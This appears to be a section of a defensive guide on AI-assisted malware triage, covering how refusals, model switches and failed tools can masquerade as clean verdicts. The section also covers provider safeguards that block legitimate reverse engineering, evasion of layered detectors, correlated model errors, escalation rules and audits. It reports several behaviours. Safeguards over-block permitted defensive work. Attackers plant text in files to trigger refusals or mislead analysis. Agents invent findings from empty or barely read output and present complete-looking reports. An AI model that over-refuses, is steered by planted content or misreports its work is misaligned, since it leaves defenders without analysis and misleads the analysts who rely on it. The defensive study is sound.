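A refusal leaves the file unanalysed, so the system must never record it as clean. This mistake is easy to make in software. Anthropic's API, for example, returns a refusal as a successful response with no content and a stop reason of "refusal". A program that checks only for connection errors, then searches the empty response for the word "malicious", finds nothing and may let the file through.

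Other failures can look like clean results too:

| What happened | How it can look | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or policy error | No threat found | Mark the file as not analysed and escalate it |
| Switch to a weaker model | An ordinary report | Record the model's name and judge the report by that model's test results |
| Time or token limit | A short, clean report | Mark the report as incomplete and list the code that the agent didn't read |
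| Failed tool | A tool that found nothing | Run the tool again or escalate |

Escalation takes people's time. In the earlier example, triage sent 1,980 files a day for deeper analysis. If the assistant failed to finish 5% of them and each took a person ten minutes, the work would occupy about two full-time analysts. Sending the unfinished files to a second model first would reduce the load, provided the team has tested that model too.

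The reason for a refusal can also be a clue to tampering. Anthropic's refusal response includes a category, such as "cyber". A biology refusal would be odd for an ordinary Windows program, and could mean that the program's author planted text to trigger the refusal, much as UAC-0099 tried to do with GuardBreaker.

### Safeguards that interrupt analysis

Many of these interruptions now come from the AI providers' own safeguards, which are separate from the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so a malware sample can trigger a block even if the analyst's request is harmless. Searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities may also trigger one. In Anthropic's apps, the request then usually goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, which stays in use for the rest of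 the conversation unless the user switches back.

By November 2026, users were regularly complaining that coding agents hindered reverse engineering. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was switching such work to Opus 4.8, in one case when a user analysed a network driver for their own 3D printer. OpenAI restricted or blocked accounts that used its agent, Codex, for this work, including that of a developer who had worked on Samsung televisions. Neither company bans reverse engineering, and an OpenAI employee called the blocks "mostly accidental".

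An account block does more damage than a refusal because it also stops the analysis of every other file. OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation's access to a model if the organisation doesn't send a separate identifier for each user. For some customers, the error can arrive partway through an answer, leaving an incomplete report that looks finished. There seems to be no public case of an attacker using a batch of samples to get a security team's account blocked, but a team that depends on one account should plan for it.

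Both providers offer verified defenders access with fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, malware analysis falls under Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers. Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, so a security company that analyses files for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, which may rule out confidential samples. It also warns that some permitted work may still be blocked.

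OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, removes the system-level safeguards that can block legitimate defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Approval applies only to particular users or services, projects and models, so the team has to check that its automated analysis runs under the approved project.

Even approved teams should keep a model that no provider can switch off. Vaughan (2026), relying on another author's review, reports that commercial safeguards blocked the analysis of evidence from the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The responders ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. A local model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and it can still refuse requests or be misled by a false description. The team should therefore test it the same way as the main assistant before an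 emergency, and put the same gates around it.

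## Arranging the analysis so that one deceived model does not settle the verdict

A capable attacker with enough time can get past any of these defences, so the system around the models should keep one model's mistake from clearing a malicious file. Security products try to do this by running several kinds of detector in sequence. CSET recommends such diversity, including safeguards that use no machine learning. The benefit of the extra detectors depends on which of them can clear a file alone and how often they make the same mistake.

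### Three layers and two thresholds

Antivirus companies don't publish their full designs, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector based on what the companies have disclosed. A file goes through up to three layers:

1. A set of 236 signatures blocks known malware, and a list of hashes clears known Windows files.
2. Boosted trees use EMBER's features to estimate the probability *p* that the file is malicious.
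3. A transformer classifies a log of the file's behaviour in an emulator.

In the standard version, the trees have one threshold. The system blocks files that score above it and sends all the others to the emulator, so the trees can never clear a file by themselves. This is slow, because emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file and most incoming files are benign. The other versions use two thresholds, set by a small number *δ*:

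clear if *p* ≤ *δ*, block if *p* ≥ 1 − *δ*, otherwise emulate

The researchers tried 12 values of *δ*, from 0.0001 to 0.037. In some versions they saved time by training the later models only on files the earlier layers had left undecided.

The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. For a company that analyses 100,000 files a day, that is at least 111 hours of computing daily, or about five machines running around the clock. One of the versions that trained fastest still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, so filtering appears to have almost no drawback on unaltered files.

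### What the attackers gained from knowing the system

Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious files by adding sections from benign programs or by appending bytes to the end. Some of their simulated attackers knew nothing about the system, while others knew the signatures, the trees, or both. An attack succeeded if at least one altered version of a file evaded detection.

In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, including when the attacker had a copy of the trees. They stopped only about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and could avoid adding material that matched them. In general, the more layers the attackers knew, the more often a file that evaded their own copy also evaded the full system. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep some signatures off customers' machines, where an attacker can extract them.

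In the standard version, an attacker who fools the trees still has to get past the behavioural model. Filtering with two thresholds removes that second check for any file whose tree score falls below *δ*. If an attacker lowers a file's score from 0.98 to 0.03, the system clears the file without emulating it when *δ* is 0.037, but still runs the emulator when *δ* is 0.003. The version with the largest *δ* and the least training data also stopped almost none of the attacks that reached its behavioural model, which had learned from 3,373 logs instead of 67,611.

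The standard version resisted attack best at almost every level of attacker knowledge. Among the others, the most robust had a *δ* of about 0.003 to 0.005. Smaller values were worse, probably because they leave more decisions to the behavioural model, which is less accurate than the trees.

The attacks also slowed the system, even when they failed. Added material slows feature extraction, and every altered file that gets past the first two layers goes to the emulator. Ten thousand such files would keep one emulator busy for more than 22 hours. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could deliberately overload a system this way. If a product passes files as safe whenever its queue is full, attackers could fill the queue and get malware through without fooling any model.

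A real attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest. The simulated attackers never changed what the malware did when it ran, and they optimised their files against copies of the early layers instead of the whole system. The evaluation also left out files that failed during processing, which a real product has to handle. The third layer's poor results come from one emulator and one model, so they are weak evidence against sandboxes in general.

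### Detectors that miss the same files

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of malware, and the system blocks a file if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, the system misses 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of malware. If they miss exactly the same files, it misses 10%, the same as with one detector.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that also fits this case. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a correlation *ρ* between the two detectors' errors,

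share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of malicious files, the chance that both miss the same one is 1% + *ρ* × 9%, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce this to 2.8%, while halving both miss rates instead would reduce it to 1.7%. A defender who picks a less accurate detector for variety may therefore be worse off. The second detector also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of benign files, together they flag up to 2%.

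Malware detectors have several reasons to fail together:

- **Shared features.** If two classifiers both use EMBER's features, a section that an attacker adds to the file changes the input to both. REPLICANT succeeded less often when its substitute differed from the target in design, features and training year, but it still worked in most cases. Variety helped, but far less than independent errors would have.
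- **Shared labels.** Two companies that train on the same antivirus votes learn the same false labels, however different their models are.
- **A shared decompiler.** If Ghidra misses a function, the similarity search, the name-recovery model and the assistant all work without it. Their agreement that the file is harmless says nothing about the missing code.

Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, measured how much a second decompiler helps. They compiled 50 malicious and 50 benign programs, decompiled each with Ghidra and another free tool, RetDec, and asked five inexpensive language models for verdicts. Giving the models both versions of the code raised the F1 score of four of them by 3.6 to 13.9 points over the better single decompiler, mainly because these models missed less malware. The fifth did slightly worse, and the larger Gemini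 2.5 Pro fell from 90.3% with RetDec alone to 85.4% with both.

The researchers also tried a rule that needed less computation, showing a model both versions only when its two separate verdicts differed. With Llama 3.3, this scored 80.3%, compared with 88.9% when the model always received both. Some malware apparently looked harmless in each version alone and malicious only in the two together, so the separate verdicts agreed on the wrong answer and the model was never shown both versions. None of the programs had protection against decompilation, and such protection could make both tools fail at once.

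Language models from different companies don't make errors independently either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

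Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of estimating the judgements, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

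Voting doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted. This experiment didn't involve malware, so the numbers won't carry over, but before relying on a second detector, a defender should run both on the same altered malware and count the files that both miss. Testing on ordinary malware isn't enough, because an attacker may change the features that both detectors rely on.

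### Four tools that check each other

SentinelLABS built a system for Mac malware in which language-model agents challenge each other's findings. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes how it works:

1. Four agents work in turn, each with its own tool: radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja (another decompiler) and IDA Pro. A script extracts everything the tool can find, so the agent can't overlook something by failing to ask for it.
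2. Each agent receives all earlier findings, confirms or rejects them, and adds its own. The system keeps rejected claims in a separate table with the reasons.
3. The agents run again in a different order and review the disputed claims.
4. Another agent writes the report, giving an address and a piece of decompiled code for each claimed capability.

The cross-checks caught several mistakes. In one sample, radare2 had turned a slash in a server address into an underscore, and Ghidra recovered the correct text. Blocking the wrong address would have had no effect. In another sample, an agent reported a "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output.

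The design is good at catching errors that come from one tool. It is weaker against an attacker who plants a false account in the file, because all four tools correctly extract the same text. Grouping evidence by its origin partly addresses this. All the agents also run on Anthropic's Claude models, and each reads its predecessors' conclusions before forming its own. In one case, only Ghidra's agent found a set of hidden strings, and the others confirmed them after the system prompted them to look. They were right, but the same procedure could spread a mistake. If at least one agent ran on a different company's model and did not see the earlier findings, its agreement would be more informative. SentinelOne describes individual successes and gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the second round adds.

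Early on, when a tool crashed, its script still printed "Analysis complete", and the agent invented findings from an empty file. The scripts now stop with an error.

### When a file has to go to a person

No model should be able to clear a file after any of these four events:

1. **Disagreement.** Two detectors give different verdicts, or two tools contradict each other on a claim that matters to the verdict. Averaging their scores would let one badly fooled model cancel out a correct one.
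2. **A parsing failure.** A tool can't read the file, or reads only part of it.
3. **An exhausted budget.** The analysis reaches its limit on time, tokens or money. A refusal belongs here too.
4. **A sharp fall in confidence.** The model becomes much less sure as it reads more of the file, or is much less sure than it was about earlier files of the same kind. The team can set the limit on unaltered files, for example at a fall that only one in 100 of them exceeds.

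The system should hold the file until someone has made a decision, but people can't review every file that triggers a rule. In Bettaieb's experiment, 19% of benign files failed at least one extraction step. At that rate, a company with 99,000 benign files a day would send nearly 19,000 to its analysts. A second parser or a sandbox should therefore examine the files first, leaving only the unresolved ones for a person. The team also has to monitor how many escalations come from each source, since an attacker can hide one important file among thousands of broken ones.

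Disagreement between two detectors is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't occur when both are wrong. If each detector misses 10% of malware and both miss the same 3.7%, disagreement exposes about 77% of the malware that at least one of them misses. The detectors agree on the other 23%, so those samples look like easy cases.

### Random audits of cleared files

The only way to find those errors is to examine files that nothing has flagged. If a fraction *m* of the cleared files is malware, an audit of *n* randomly chosen files finds at least one with probability

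1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of cleared files are malware, an audit of 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an audit of 3,000 has a 95% chance. In the triage example from the start, the attacker's campaign left about 50 malicious files among 98,000 cleared ones, or 0.05%. An audit of 1,000 cleared files from that day would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

At ten minutes per file, auditing 1,000 files takes 167 hours, roughly one analyst's working month. A team could spread the audit over the month at about 50 files a day. The audit will rarely catch a small campaign on its first day, but it makes a long one risky for the attacker. When the audit finds something, the team should search the archive for similar files, because the same trick has probably worked before.

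The sample must include files that the models cleared with high confidence. Checking only the uncertain ones would miss a well-made attack, for the same reason that crude tricks dominated the phishing pages in Apruzzese's study. Finding no malware in 3,000 files suggests with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% are malware, but 0.1% of 98,000 files a day is still 98. At that rate, if auditors recognise only 80% of the malware they examine, their chance of finding any in 1,000 files drops from 63% to 55%.

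The model that cleared the files should not audit them, because it will mostly repeat its own errors. If it repeats 90% of them, its chance of finding anything in 1,000 files is about 10%, and the team would take the result as proof that the files are safe. A different model from the same provider is not much better, since Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider. The auditor should be a person, or at least a method that uses different evidence, such as a long sandbox run for files that a static model cleared.

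A team can automatically check a model for contradictions with little effort and no labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which was true, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. A team could similarly ask an assistant, in separate questions, whether a function sends data out and whether it sends nothing out. This check misses a model that gives the same false account both times.

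### Analysts who accept a fluent report

Sending a file to a person helps only if the person checks it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People with this bias follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system didn't flag.

The best experiment with security analysts concerns suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 analysts each sort 25 emails, some with Microsoft's AI agent and some without. For some malicious emails, Bono replaced the agent's correct verdict with a false benign one and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those working without the agent missed 17%. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, so analysts were most easily misled by false benign verdicts, the kind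 of error a malware author wants.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that people shouldn't review the agent's benign verdicts, since they mostly agree with them. With that arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but an attacker has to fool only the agent. It would be better to have people examine a small random sample of emails without seeing the verdict, as the group without the agent did.

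The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took more work. G DATA (2026) reports that, because it's easy, some malware researchers regularly ask a chatbot to untangle obfuscated code and treat the answer as fact, even though they know it is probably partly made up.

The remedy is to make checking easy as well. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where they built an assistant for sorting alerts. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases in which they tried it. The researchers attribute this mainly to how easily analysts could verify the output, which presented evidence in the form they already used and included screenshots of the lookups. The reuse rate shows that analysts trusted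 the output, but some of what they reused may have been wrong.

### What to check by hand

An analyst who can't repeat the whole investigation should concentrate on the few claims that would change the verdict. Zeltser suggests asking whether the evidence for a claim is a string, code capable of the behaviour, or an observation of the sample doing it. A string alone is weak evidence. For code, the analyst should open the cited address and read the function. If a claim is false, the analyst should recheck every conclusion that relied on it.

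The most important thing to check about a benign verdict is what the agent didn't read, which the tool log shows. Doria and colleagues examined 17 runs in which an agent had understood nothing about the program. In 12 of them, the agent made no more than two useful tool calls but still delivered a complete report full of invented claims. All 12 runs used open models, and the strongest commercial models always did some real work, but the check takes only seconds, so it is worth doing for them too.

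Checking takes skill, which analysts may lose if an assistant does all the reading. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) watched 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineer two programs, one with a language model and one without. Novices gained understanding roughly twice as fast with the model, but it made little difference to experts. Three participants reported a vulnerability that the model had invented and spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

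Participants who named more functions and variables themselves also understood more, but names supplied by the model were not linked to understanding. This may be because people who understand a program find it easier to name its parts. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name also forces the analyst to commit to an idea of what the code does. The models dated from 2024, and today's would help more, which makes it easier for analysts to neglect practice.

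None of these studies measured whether analysts lose skill over several years. It still seems sensible to have each analyst regularly analyse a file from raw binary to verdict without an assistant. The random audits provide the files, so this takes no extra time. On other files, analysts can write down their own verdict before opening the assistant's report, because *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. A team can also occasionally add known malware with a false benign report to the queue and count how often analysts accept the report.

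### An acceptance checklist

The team that will rely on a tool should run these checks itself, whether it bought the tool or built it.

| Subject | Accept the tool only if |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Its developers state what their test attackers knew, what output they saw and how many queries they made |
| Detection | It meets the team's target on recent and altered files, at a false positive rate the analysts can handle |
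| Power to clear | The team knows which components can clear a file alone, and has attacked each of them |
| Shared weaknesses | The team has counted the altered files that both this tool and its existing ones miss |
| Failures | Corrupt, oversized, refused and timed-out files all reach the escalation queue, and none counts as clean |
| Load | A flood of slow files delays verdicts but doesn't clear anything |
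| Evidence | An analyst can trace any important claim to a place in the file within a few minutes |
| Audits | The team can draw a random sample of cleared files with the verdicts hidden |
| Changes | The team learns of a new model, prompt or threshold early enough to repeat the tests |
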